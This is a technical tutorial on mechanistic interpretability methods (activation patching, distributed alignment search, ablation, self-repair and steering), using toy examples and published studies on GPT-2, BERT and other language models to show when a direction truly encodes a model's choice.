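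The logit difference can also mislead, because a patch that merely damages the model can look like a success. Suppose the logits for the money and the car are 2 and 6 in the corrupted run, and the clean difference is 4. A patch that lowers the car's logit to 2 and leaves the money's unchanged moves the difference from −4 to 0, an effect of 0.5, without making the money more attractive. Researchers should therefore check each logit as well as the difference.

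### Choosing prompts and controls

Some early studies made the corrupted prompt by adding random noise to the vectors of its key tokens. Zhang and Nanda found that the noise could change the conclusion. In a test of factual recall in GPT-2 XL, the largest effects in the middle layers were two to five times higher with noise than with a matched replacement, such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower". Noise also disturbed the attention heads that copy the right name in GPT-2 small. These heads normally gave the right name 0.58 of their attention, but with noise they gave the two names 0.26 and 0.21. Matched prompts avoid this problem because the model processes ordinary text in both runs.

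A patch can only detect information that differs between the two prompts. When Zhang and Nanda changed the second "John", most of their tests found just one of the three main name-copying heads. When they changed the first "John" and "Mary" instead, almost every method found all three.

In the car-or-money example, the $9,000 and $1,000 prompts differ in the sum, the evaluation, the commitment and the answer label, so a successful patch could have transferred any of them. A better source prompt lists the car first, as "a", and $9,000 second, as "b". The model answers "b" both there and in the $1,000 prompt, where the car is second. If the direction encodes the label or the position, patching it into the $1,000 prompt leaves the answer at "b". If it encodes that the money is more favourable, the answer changes to "a", which neither unpatched run gave. The direction might still encode only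 the size of the sum, which researchers can test, as before, by keeping the options fixed and changing the context.

Several controls make the result easier to interpret. Copying an activation into its own run should not change the output. If it does, the code has an error. Patching the whole vector at the same layer and position shows how large an effect any direction there could have. If that patch has no effect, a failed patch along v is no evidence against v in particular. Patching from a source prompt with different wording but the same choice should not change the choice. This control would have revealed the problem with PC1 in the invented model.

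Che and Li run their tests only when the natural difference between the two kinds of prompt is clearly greater than zero, because dividing by a tiny difference can make any effect look large. They recommend testing both directions of patching with values that occur on natural prompts. Even these values can create a state that no prompt would produce when they are combined with the rest of another activation.

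Researchers should also patch other directions by a similar amount. Huang and Liu compared head 26 with a control head and found that replacing the control head had almost no effect on the logit difference. But this changed the activations only 4.4% as much as replacing head 26 did. As they acknowledge, the comparison therefore cannot show that an equally large change elsewhere would also have had little effect.

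## When does a successful patch give the wrong answer?

A patch along a direction can change a model's choice exactly as predicted even though the model doesn't normally use that direction. This happened with PC1 in the invented model because wording and choice were correlated, and balanced prompts revealed the mistake. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes a problem that balanced prompts don't prevent, in which the patch itself creates the signal that changes the output.

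### A coordinate that never varies

Suppose B reaches the output through the residual stream and bypasses an MLP layer with two coordinates of its own, c and d. The value of c is 1 when the model favours the first option and −1 when it favours the second, but nothing later in the model depends on c. The value of d is 0 on every prompt, but the output would change if d did:

score = 5B + 10d

Since d is always 0, the model makes the same choices as before. We test the direction v = (1, 1)/√2 on a prompt with B = 1 and (c, d) = (1, 0), which scores 5, by patching the MLP layer along v from a prompt with (c, d) = (−1, 0). The coordinate along v is 1/√2 in the current run and −1/√2 in the source, so the patch changes it by −√2. This adds −√2 v = (−1, −1) to the current activation, which becomes (0, −1).

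| What the patch replaces | (c, d) afterwards | Score |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | (1, 0) | 5 |
| c | (−1, 0) | 5 |
| d | (1, 0) | 5 |
| both c and d | (−1, 0) | 5 |
| the part along v | (0, −1) | −5 |

The patch along v produces the source prompt's score exactly, but replacing the whole layer has no effect. This can happen because v combines two unrelated properties, c and d. The prompts differ along v only because c differs, and v affects the output only through d. To match the source's coordinate along v, the patch changes c and d together, giving d a value it never has on a real prompt.

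Makelov and colleagues call a direction like c causally disconnected and a direction like d dormant. They call it an interpretability illusion when researchers conclude from such a patch that the model uses v. Their toy network is the same as this one, except with weights of 1 and 2 instead of 5 and 10.

### Two cases in GPT-2

Real MLP layers can have many such directions. In GPT-2 Small, each MLP layer computes 3,072 hidden values and then projects them down to the 768 dimensions of the residual stream. This projection discards at least 2,304 of the 3,072 dimensions, so later layers can't depend on them. Any direction among the hidden values is therefore the sum of a part that the projection discards and a part that it passes to the residual stream.

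Makelov and colleagues used the same task as Zhang and Nanda, where John's name appears twice and GPT-2 Small should answer "Mary". Earlier research had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 (counting from 0) signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and that heads in later layers use this signal to copy the other name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads but contributes little to the task.

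The team patched between sentences that differed only in the order of the first two names. Both unpatched runs favour "Mary", but a patch that transfers the position signal should make the model attend to the wrong position and answer "John". They used DAS to find one direction in the MLP's hidden values and another in the residual stream after layer 8. The table shows how far each patch reduced the logit difference between the two names, as a percentage of its unpatched value, so 100% means the names are tied.

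| What the patch replaced | MLP: reduction | MLP: answers changed | Residual stream: reduction | Residual stream: answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | −8% | 0.0% | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 4.2% | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Read part of the direction | 13.5% | 0.2% | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Unread part of the direction | 0% | 0.0% | 13.9% | 0.4% |

The MLP direction behaves much like v. Patching it nearly halves the logit difference, although patching the whole MLP slightly increases that difference. Most of the effect disappears without the unread part, which distinguishes the two name orders in ordinary sentences much better than the read part does. The team found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random matrices, so the effect doesn't depend on anything the layer had learned.

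The residual stream direction is their success case. Later layers together read every dimension of the residual stream, so the team considered only the 192 dimensions that the three main name-copying heads use to direct their attention. Removing the part of the direction outside those dimensions made little difference. They also calculated which direction most shifts those heads' attention from one name to the other. That direction had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the DAS direction, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. This is strong evidence because the calculation relied on how the heads work, not on the results of patches.

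In the second case, the team patched from "The Colosseum is in" into "The Eiffel Tower is in" to change the answer from "Paris" to "Rome". The conference version (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024), which has the same title, reports doing this in GPT-2 XL for 40 pairs of facts, with a separate direction for each pair. The patches could change the answer, but the effect disappeared when the team used only the read part of each direction, and patching the whole MLP barely affected the logits. The difference between the two prompts' activations had a cosine of about 0.9 with the unread part and about 0.4 with the read part.

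Makelov and colleagues also prove that for each such patch, a small permanent edit to the layer's weights gives the same MLP output at the patched token. This may explain why researchers can edit facts in layers that don't seem to store them. Likewise, if editing a layer's weights changed a model's choice between a car and money, that would not show that the layer stores the preference.

### Is it an illusion?

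In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the label "illusion". They point out that activations naturally vary along directions that later layers ignore, so directions with an unread part are to be expected and simply reflect how the network represents information. Geiger, who helped develop DAS, is also an author of the conference version of Makelov et al.'s paper.

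Wu and colleagues first argue that comparing a direction with its read part can reject good directions. Suppose we treat c, d and B as a single layer. B carries the choice, so the B axis should pass. But the score depends only on 10d + 5B, so the read part of the B axis is (0, 0.4, 0.2) in the order c, d, B. Wu and colleagues calculate that patching the read part in the equivalent toy network gives only 20% of the full effect.

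This figure comes from leaving the read part at its length of about 0.45, but the patching formula needs a unit vector. At unit length, the patch turns (1, 0, 1) into (1, −0.8, 0.6), which scores −5, the full effect. The counterexample therefore fails as stated, but the corrected test has a different problem. When the layer includes B, it passes v as well as the B axis, because their read parts point the same way.

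What counts as an illusion thus depends on how the network is divided into components. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that rotating the toy network's hidden layer can make the illusory direction look like the faithful one. They defend the boundaries between components in real models by citing findings that attention heads and MLP layers do different kinds of work.

Wu and colleagues also dispute the experiments. They regard changing 4.2% of answers as a failure to find anything, since GPT-2 gets over 90% of these sentences right. They add that the logit difference can fall by a large percentage when almost nothing has changed. For example, lowering the probability of the right name from 50.5% to 50.25% halves the logit difference. But the average logit difference in these sentences was about 3.5, or odds of 33 to 1, so a reduction of nearly half is substantial. Makelov and colleagues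 argue that several components often share a signal, and that three components with effects of this size would together change the answer.

The objection to the experiment on facts is stronger. A direction fitted to one pair of prompts only has to make the model return the source prompt's answer, and the team didn't test it on other facts. The conference version suggests the effect is strongest when DAS overfits a small dataset. This objection doesn't apply to the experiment on names, which used different names, objects, places and sentence templates for testing.

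When Wu and colleagues repeated the search on names, DAS changed 70% of answers when applied to the residual stream after layer 8, but only 4% when applied to the MLP's hidden values. So the two sides largely agree about where the position signal is, but disagree about what a successful patch should establish. Wu and colleagues consider an explanation faithful to the extent that it predicts what the network does under a chosen set of interventions. Makelov and colleagues want to know which route the signal takes when nobody intervenes.

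In the invented model, a patch along v lowers the score by 10 and a patch along (1, −1)/√2 raises it by 10, so another possible interpretation is that the layer contains two signals that cancel out. Makelov and colleagues can't exclude this in GPT-2, but they doubt that features with strong individual effects would often cancel almost exactly. The conclusion about preference is the same under either interpretation. When c changes from 1 to −1 on real prompts, the layer's contribution to the score stays at 0, so the model isn't using v to choose.

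### Checking a direction for preference

Suppose DAS finds a direction in an MLP layer that behaves like "the money is better than the car". Researchers should compare patching this direction with patching the whole MLP activation, and with patching only the part of the direction that affects the layer's output, rescaled to unit length. If patching the full direction reverses the choice but the other two patches have little effect, the first patch has probably activated a dormant pathway. Researchers should also check that DAS fails when the layer has random weights, as in the earlier control with untrained networks.

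Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the residual stream instead, because no earlier component can send information past it at the same token position. But separating the read and unread parts is harder there, since researchers must first find which later heads use the preference. A direction that predicts those heads' attention would be much more convincing than one that only changes the answer.

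### Activations that no prompt produces

The original model also never produces the patched activation (0, −1), because d is 0 on every prompt. In a projection plot of the MLP layer, PC1 would be the c axis, so the patched dot would land midway between the two clusters, where there are no other dots. The change in d would not appear on that axis.

In November 2025, Grant and colleagues examined this problem more generally. Patching can produce unnatural activations even when the patched values are natural, just as steering with a large multiple of a direction can. Suppose the natural activations fill a disc of radius r around the origin. Combining the first coordinate of (r, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, r) gives (r, r), which is r√2 from the centre, so it lies outside the disc. They prove that swapping coordinates eventually produces a point outside the natural region unless that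 region is a box aligned with the axes.

They also measured the effect with three methods: adding the difference between two group means, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction (a sum of a few learned directions), and Boundless DAS. For each, they calculated the earth mover's distance, the least movement needed to turn one cloud of points into another. The distance between natural and altered activations was larger than the distance between samples of natural activations. They stress that this doesn't by itself invalidate the methods or their conclusions.

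Some departures from the natural distribution are harmless to most claims about the model. In the first version of the invented model, patching B into (10, 1) gave (10, −1), which neither original prompt produced, but this didn't matter because the output doesn't depend on A. A new combination can also be harmless when later layers depend only on which side of a boundary a value falls on. For example, if they use only the sign of a coordinate, replacing 3 with 1 doesn't change the output, even if 1 never occurs with the rest of that activation.

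Harmful departures activate what Grant and colleagues call hidden pathways, meaning parts of the network that are inactive on natural inputs. They give an example with four input values and three units, where a unit outputs 0 if its sum is negative:

- unit 1 = max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)
- unit 2 = max(0, h₂ − 0.5)
- unit 3 = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

We can relabel their two classes as choosing the money and choosing the car. The network picks the money if the units add up to more than 0. The natural activations are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0) for the money, and (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) for the car. Unit 3 is 0 for all four.

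The difference between the group means is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the first car activation gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the network now picks the money, but only because unit 3 has risen to 0.5. Adding it to the second car activation gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5). The network again picks the money, this time through unit 1, as it does for one of the natural activations. The success rate is 100%, but the first success depends on unit 3, which plays no part in the network's ordinary choices.

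An altered activation can also have delayed effects. In an extension of the example, a second input represents the context. The altered activation produces the intended answer when this input is small, but a third answer once it exceeds 0.75. Unaltered activations produce that third answer only above 1. Similarly, a patch might make a language model pick the money in every test prompt but refuse to answer later in a long conversation. Grant and colleagues note that nobody can test every context.

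### Keeping patches close to natural activations

Grant and colleagues address this by adding a penalty during the DAS search. For each patch, they average natural activations from prompts that already have the combination of values the patch should produce. The penalty increases with the patched activation's distance from this average. In a model based on Llama, small penalties brought patched activations closer to natural ones without reducing patch accuracy.

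They also tested a version of the penalty that applies only to the directions DAS identified as causal. On artificial data with ten classes, training with this penalty alone gave an earth mover's distance of 0.007, compared with 0.032 for ordinary DAS, and both methods were more than 99% accurate. The directions found with the penalty also worked better on groups of classes not used in the search.

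However, the average of natural activations may not be natural. In the example with three units, the average of the two money activations is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which makes every unit 0, so the network doesn't pick the money. A penalty that pulled patches towards this average would therefore favour the wrong answer. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that they can't reliably distinguish harmful departures from natural activations from harmless ones, and that the penalty reduces both.

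In a study of preference, researchers could record the range of each later neuron's activation on natural prompts where the model picks the money. They could then patch the direction into prompts where it picks the car and look for neurons outside their recorded ranges. If keeping those neurons within their ranges stops the patch from changing the choice, the patch depended on unnatural activity. Researchers should also repeat successful patches in other contexts, such as after a long conversation or with a different answer format.

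Whether a departure is harmful depends on what researchers want to show. A patch that works through a hidden pathway is enough to show that they can control the model's choice, but not how the model ordinarily chooses.

### When the map does the computing

DAS looks for a variable by rotating the activations, which is a linear operation. Researchers could replace the rotation with a more flexible invertible function to find concepts that models may encode non-linearly. But *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that with no further restriction on the function, this test can succeed for almost any hypothesis.

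More precisely, they prove that a perfect map exists between any network and any algorithm under five conditions:

1. The possible inputs can be listed, as texts can.
2. Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
3. At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
4. The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.
5. The network solves the task that the algorithm solves.

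The second condition means an activation identifies its prompt, so a sufficiently complex map can itself compute the algorithm's variables. The third means the map can then produce an activation that gives whatever output the algorithm predicts.

The balanced version of the invented model shows how this can happen. Suppose someone proposes that the model first computes P, which is 1 if A and B have the same sign and −1 otherwise, and then picks the first option if P has the same sign as A. This procedure gives the right choice for every prompt, although the model never computes P and its score doesn't depend on A.

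We can test the proposal by replacing each activation (A, B) with (A, B × the sign of A), so that the sign of the second coordinate is P. If the current activation is (10, 1) and the source is (−10, 1), the new coordinates are (10, 1) and (−10, −1). Swapping in the source's second coordinate gives (10, −1), which stays the same when we reverse the map and scores −5. The patched model picks the second option, as the proposal predicts, even though both prompts originally led to the first.

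The proposal passes for all 16 pairs of activations, so its interchange intervention accuracy is 100%. It passes because the map combines A with B, which the model never does. No patch along a single direction would pass all 16 tests.

Sutter and colleagues found similar results in language models. They used Pythia, a family of small open models, and sentences that the model must complete with the right name, like those in the GPT-2 experiments. They hypothesized that the model computes which of two orders the names appear in. Only the two larger of the four model sizes they tested learned the task. With a flexible non-linear map, however, accuracy was close to 100% even for untrained models with random weights.

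Flexible maps also removed evidence about where a network represents a variable. In a small network that compared pairs of objects, linear maps worked much worse in the third layer than in earlier ones, but non-linear maps worked almost perfectly in all three. For one proposed algorithm in the same network, though, accuracy stayed around 50% even with the non-linear map, probably because the map was too small. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but researchers may not be able to find it from limited data.

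### What restores content to the test?

One option is to allow only linear maps. In the largest Pythia model, the accuracy of linear maps rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, while the most flexible map was nearly perfect from the start. This makes the linear result more informative, but Sutter and colleagues admit they can't formally justify that intuition. The restriction is reasonable when there is independent evidence that the concept is encoded linearly. Otherwise, it could miss a variable the model uses. It also doesn't rule out the dormant-pathway problem, since v is a single linear direction.

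The map can also be required to work on new material. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the non-linear map failed on the new names. A map trained on preferences between money and cars should therefore also work for options absent from its training data, such as tasks or policies. This is harder to achieve by memorising prompts, but as with probes, success doesn't rule out a confound shared by every topic.

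Researchers can also compare maps of different complexity and report the accuracy of each, but Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how much complexity is too much. Two controls help in a study of preference. One is to repeat the fit on the untrained network. The other is to fit the map to an algorithm that makes the same choices through an implausible variable, such as P. If the map is as accurate in either control as it is for the proposed evaluation, its accuracy is no evidence that the model computes that evaluation.

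## What does removing a direction show, and what if nothing changes?

A patch puts a new value into the model, so it can succeed by adding a signal that the model doesn't normally use. Ablation takes a value away, which tests whether the model can make the same choice without it. To ablate a direction, researchers give every prompt the same coordinate along it:

h' = h − ((h − μ) · v) v

Here h and v are as in the patching formula, and μ is the mean activation over a reference set of prompts. For every prompt, the new coordinate along v is μ · v, and everything perpendicular to v is unchanged. Ablating PC1 would move every dot in a projection plot onto one vertical line.

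In the invented model, μ is (0, 0) and PC1 from the original plot is (10, 1)/√101. Removing PC1 from (10, 1) leaves (0, 0), which has a score of 0, so the model no longer favours either option. A new prompt with the same wording and the opposite choice is at (10, −1). Its coordinate on PC1 is 99/√101, so the ablation subtracts about (9.80, 0.98) and leaves about (0.20, −1.98). The score goes from −5 to about −9.9.

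| Activation | Score before | After removing PC1 | After removing A | After removing B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 1) | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| (10, −1) | −5 | −9.9 | −5 | 0 |
| (−10, 1) | 5 | 9.9 | 5 | 0 |
| (−10, −1) | −5 | 0 | −5 | 0 |

Removing PC1 eliminates the choice on two prompts and nearly doubles the score on the other two. As in the earlier patches along PC1, clearing A also changes B, here by about one unit. If tested only on the original two prompts, the ablation would have looked like a complete success. Across all four, the average size of the score falls only from 5 to 4.95, so researchers who reported only the average might conclude that the ablation did nothing.

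### What should replace the value?

Researchers can also set the coordinate to zero, or copy it from a randomly chosen prompt, which is called resample ablation. In the invented model zero and the mean are the same, but this is an accident of where the coordinates start. Suppose B were 4 when the model picks the first option and 2 when it picks the second, with a score of 5(B − 3). The choices and scores are the same as before. On a prompt where B is 4, the three methods now give different results:

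- the mean, 3, gives a score of 0
- zero gives a score of −15, three times as far from a tie as any natural prompt
- a value from another prompt gives 5 or −5, depending on the prompt

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) also calls zero arbitrary, because nothing makes it a neutral state for a model's components. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways a replacement can do damage. Deletion removes information about the prompt, while spoofing inserts false information, so that the model processes the prompt as if it were a different one or unlike anything in its training data. The scores of −15 and −9.9 (in the table) are both examples of spoofing.

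To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson searched for the constant replacement that damages the model's predictions least. They tested this on single attention heads and MLP layers in GPT-2 small, which had to complete a sentence with the right name. For the median component, the best constant caused 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 18% as much as resample ablation and 33% as much as mean ablation. None of these replacements carries information about the prompt, so Li and Janson attribute the extra damage from the other three to spoofing.

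Mean ablation is a reasonable default for choices, but the reference prompts should be balanced. If the model picks the money in 80% of them, the mean is biased towards the money.

### If nothing changes

If removing a direction doesn't change the model's choice, the model may not use that direction. The choice could also stay the same because other directions carry the same information, because later layers compensate for the loss, or because the researchers ablated the wrong layer or token.

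The place is the easiest of these to check. If a model computes B in layer 10 and uses it in layer 20, flattening the B axis at layer 5 or layer 25 has no effect. Removing the value from its original token also has no effect if an attention head has already copied it to the final token. As with patching, researchers can check the place by replacing the whole activation there, in this case with its mean. Even if that has no effect, the layer may still contribute. For example, *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) reports on a small model that recovers from corrupted inputs. Removing all eight attention heads in a single layer left accuracy close to normal, averaged over the layers tested, because the recovery builds up over several layers.

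To see what redundancy does, suppose the invented model holds three copies of B, each 1 or −1, and later layers go by the majority:

score = 5 × the sign of (B₁ + B₂ + B₃)

When all three copies are 1, the score is 5. Removing one or two copies leaves it at 5, and removing all three brings it to 0. Researchers who removed the copies one at a time would find no effect each time and might conclude that the model uses none of them.

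If the later layers averaged the copies instead, removing one copy would lower the score from 5 to 3.33, removing two would lower it to 1.67, and removing all three would lower it to 0. The model's choice would stay the same after the first two removals, but the logit difference would fall each time. An unchanged choice is therefore weak evidence that a removal had no effect, particularly on prompts where the model strongly favours one option.

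The test for redundancy is to remove several directions together:

h' = h − V Vᵀ (h − μ)

The columns of V are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace to remove. They must be perpendicular because removing two overlapping directions one after the other can put back part of the first. If removing each direction alone changes little but removing the whole subspace eliminates the choice, the directions probably carry the same information.

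Removing one direction is sometimes enough to clear several copies. In the example with three copies, the difference between the mean activations of the two choices is (2, 2, 2), and removing that direction clears all three. It would not clear a copy at another token or one that a later layer recomputes from the prompt.

### Amnesic probing and its random controls

The larger the subspace, the more likely it is that its removal damages the model for reasons unrelated to the choice. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, confronted this problem in an early study of BERT. They asked whether BERT uses grammatical information to predict words, and removed that information by iterative nullspace projection:

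1. Train a linear probe to predict the property, such as a word's part of speech, from the activations.
2. Remove the directions that the probe relies on.
3. Train a new probe on what is left, and repeat until no probe does better than always guessing the most common label.

They then measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. The table gives results for BERT's last layer when the word to be predicted was visible in the input. Unmodified BERT was right 94% of the time.

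| Property | Probe accuracy (always guessing the most common label) | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76% (11%) | 738 | 7% | 12% |
| Part of speech, fine | 90% (13%) | 585 | 12% | 56% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92% (32%) | 264 | 62% | 90% |
| Named entity | 94% (86%) | 133 | 83% | 93% |
| Start of a phrase | 85% (59%) | 36 | 94% | 94% |
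| End of a phrase | 83% (59%) | 22 | 94% | 94% |

A probe could tell whether a word began a phrase, but BERT predicted words just as well after that information was removed. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT had already used the phrase boundaries in earlier layers. Across the six properties they tested, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the effect of removal.

The null result also depended on the prompt. When BERT had to infer a hidden word from its context, removing the directions that encode phrase ends lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while removing random directions lowered it only to 57.3%. The effect is small, but it appears in the setting where sentence structure would be more useful for predicting the word.

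The random control matters most in the row for grammatical relations. BERT's activations have only 768 dimensions, and removing 738 random directions did nearly as much damage as removing the directions for grammatical relations. The fall from 94% to 7% is therefore weaker evidence that BERT depends on these relations than it would seem without the control.

*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment for the first three properties. For two of them, removing random directions now did more damage than removing the targeted ones, so the original method gave no evidence that BERT uses those properties. The paper then tested mean projection, which removes one direction per label, running from the mean of the activations with that label to the mean of the rest. After it removed 41 directions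 for grammatical relations, probes for the property did little better than guessing, and word accuracy fell to 79%, compared with 94% after removing 41 random directions. BERT does seem to use grammatical relations, but removing them lowered word accuracy by about 15 percentage points, not 87.

As a further check, both teams gave BERT the correct labels back and retrained the final step of word prediction. Accuracy should recover if the removal had destroyed only the property. For grammatical relations, accuracy reached 87% after iterative nullspace projection and 97% after mean projection. Much of the original damage therefore came from losing other information.

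For a choice between two options, mean projection removes a single direction, the difference between the means of the two groups. In the invented model, that direction is PC1 when computed from the original prompts and the B axis when computed from the balanced ones, so a more precise removal method doesn't make up for confounded prompts.

When researchers remove only one direction, removing one random direction is a weak control. In 2,560 dimensions, a random direction accounts on average for 1/2,560, or about 0.04%, of an activation's squared distance from the mean. A first component with 70.7% of the variance accounts for about 1,800 times as much. Removing the random direction will therefore almost never change the model's choice, even if the model is sensitive to any large disturbance. A stricter control shifts the activation in a random direction by as much as the ablation moved it.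 Researchers can also remove another component with similar variance, which keeps the altered activation closer to natural ones.

### Do later layers repair the damage?

A component may seem unnecessary because other components compensate when researchers remove it. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied this in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model on 1,209 factual prompts. The researchers replaced one layer's output at a time with that layer's output on other prompts, and compared each layer's direct and total effects. The direct effect is what the layer's output itself adds to the logit of the model's top answer. The total effect is how much that logit changes when researchers replace the output and let the later layers respond.

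For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. It should be at least as large, since the later layers also lose whatever they took from the missing output. After the team replaced attention layer 18, for example, attention layer 20 contributed more than usual, and some later MLP layers lowered the top answer's logit less than they normally do. In the middle of the network, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

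Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single attention heads while models processed ordinary text. If a head adds 0.5 to the right token's logit but removing the head lowers the logit by only 0.2, they count the other 0.3 as self-repair. They found self-repair for many heads in the later layers of several models. The amount varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes it exceeded what the head had originally added.

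Normalisation causes part of the repair, very roughly 30% by their estimate. Before computing logits, a model divides the residual stream by a factor proportional to the stream's size. Removing a head usually shrinks the stream, so everything that remains has more effect on the logits. This effect can be large when the removed direction has high variance. Suppose the invented model divided each activation by its length before reading B. The activation (10, 1) would score 5 × 1/10.05, or about 0.5. Removing A would leave (0, 1), which scores 5. The ablation would multiply the score by ten, although A has nothing to do with which option wins. Researchers can exclude this effect by holding the normalisation factor at its value from the unmodified run.

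Another part comes from what Rushing and Nanda call anti-erasure. Suppose an early component adds x to a logit and a later one, in response, subtracts 0.7x. Removing the early component also removes the later subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3x even though no other component has compensated for the loss.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that this accounts for self-repair in general. They asked four models whether statements were true, using pairs of statements that differed in one detail. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict. The team moved these core neurons in steps from their natural value to their value on the partner statement, and measured the contribution of 81 later units at each step. They fitted a straight line to each unit:

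contribution = own + γλ

λ is 1 at the core's natural value, 0 at the midpoint of the pair and −1 at the partner's value. A unit that only switches on when the core fails would stay flat and then rise. Instead, 68 of the 81 units had a reliable slope, and lines fitted at three values of λ predicted the contributions at two others well. In 52 units the slope was negative, meaning that the unit pushed harder against the verdict the more strongly the core supported it.

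On this account, the standard ablations change a component by an amount the experimenter doesn't control. In the earlier example, where B is 4 or 2, setting B to zero corresponds to λ = −3. Two studies that both "remove" a component may therefore change it by quite different amounts and find different amounts of repair.

The evidence that self-repair has a single explanation is narrower than the claim. Ahmad and colleagues studied one kind of question at one token, and chose units that promote or suppress words about truth and falsity. Rushing and Nanda, who doubted that self-repair has a single mechanism, worked with a million tokens of varied text. Still, opposition between components is common in ordinary processing. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that adjacent layers partly reverse each other's contributions in five of seven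 families of open models, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. The second layer also adjusts the strength of its correction depending on what the first layer wrote.

A study of preference can address this by running the ablation twice, once normally and once with the later components frozen at their values from the unmodified run. If the choice stays the same in the normal run but changes in the frozen one, later layers are compensating. In the anti-erasure example, the logit falls by 0.3x in the normal run and by x in the frozen one. The first figure is the net effect of removing the early component, and the second is what that component contributes when it is present. A weakness of the frozen run is that it combines an altered activation with later outputs that would never occur alongside it.

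### An axis for language

In *Steering the Language Axis* (August 2026), Srivastav ablated a direction found by PCA, as one would to test a direction from a projection plot of choices. He wanted to know what determines the language in which a model answers. He recorded activations from Qwen 3.5-2B (24 layers) and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct (16 layers) on 20,000 pairs of sentences with the same meaning in English and Chinese, and another 20,000 in English and Spanish. For each layer, he computed 150 principal components and kept the one that best separated the two languages, measured by Cohen's d.

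This selection, along with earlier studies that decoded language from activations, is the evidence that the axis separates the languages. Srivastav doesn't report how accurately the axis classifies new sentences. The axis can also separate the languages better at some layers than at others, so a weak result at one layer might only reflect a poor axis there.

Srivastav then tested the axis on other sentences, generating over 1.26 million texts in all. He steered the model by adding a multiple of the average gap between the two languages to the activations at one layer. The table gives the share of Chinese characters in Qwen's answers when he added five times that gap at layer 18. In the random control, he added a vector of the same length in a random direction.

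| Prompt | No change | Language axis | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, steered towards Chinese | 0.000 | 0.994 | 0.027 |
| Chinese, steered towards English | 0.890 | 0.001 | 0.866 |

The control shows that not every disturbance of this size switches the language. It was less conclusive in Llama, where random vectors in the late layers sometimes partly changed the language.

Ablation had a much more limited effect. Srivastav removed the axis with the same formula as above, one layer at a time. On Chinese prompts, removing it from Qwen's early and middle layers left the share of Chinese characters at 0.890. Removing it from the last layer reduced the share to 0.176, and most of the output became English. In Llama, removing it from the last layer reduced the share from 0.934 to 0.26. Removing the axis did not fully suppress the language, particularly in Spanish. Srivastav concludes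 that the models encode language partly redundantly, over several dimensions.

Redundancy is plausible, because the rest of the activation still encodes the Chinese words in the prompt. But the contrast with steering also has a simpler explanation. The mean μ lies midway between the two languages, so ablation moves a typical activation by half the gap, while steering with a multiple of five moves it ten times as far. A model could depend on this one axis and still answer in Chinese at the midpoint, if it defaults to the prompt's language when the axis favors neither.

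The result at the last layer is also uncertain. Srivastav describes random controls for steering but not for ablation, and both models tended to collapse into repetition when he steered at their last layer. Random shifts of the same length as the ablation would show whether the fall to 0.176 is specific to the language axis.

Something similar to the return to English can happen in studies of choice. A model that has lost its preference must still answer, and it may default to a simple rule, such as picking the first option. If the order of options is balanced, half of its answers would then match its original choices by chance, so researchers should compare the ablated model's answers with that default as well as with its original answers.

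One could test redundancy directly by removing more and more of the components that separate the languages, and comparing each result with the effect of removing other components that account for as much variance. If the model kept answering in Spanish until the fourth component was removed, and removing the other components didn't stop it, the language would probably be spread over at least four dimensions at that layer.

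## If steering along a direction changes choices, does the model use that direction?

Steering adds the same vector to a model's activations on every prompt:

h' = h + αv

The size of the coefficient α sets how far the activation moves along the unit vector v, and its sign sets which way. Steering moves every dot on a projection plot by the same distance in the same direction, so it preserves the differences between prompts, unlike patching and ablation.

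Adding αv to an activation x changes a linear choice score w · x by α(w · v), so the experiment measures how strongly the output responds to v. It doesn't measure how much activations vary along v without intervention, and if they don't vary along v, the model can't base its ordinary choices on that direction.

Suppose we add the dormant coordinate d from the MLP example to the balanced version of the invented model. The score is then 5B + 10d, and d is 0 on every prompt. The table shows the change needed to reverse the choice when A is 10 and B is 1, and how each direction behaves across the four prompts.

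| Direction | Shift that turns the score from 5 to −5 | Natural standard deviation | Correlation with the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | none | 10 | 0 |
| B | −2 | 1 | 1 |
| d | −1 | 0 | undefined |
| PC1 of the original plot | −20.1 | 9.95 | 0.01 |

Steering along B, d or the old PC1 reverses the choice, but only B explains the choices the model makes without steering. As with patching, steering along the old PC1 works only because the shift also lowers B.

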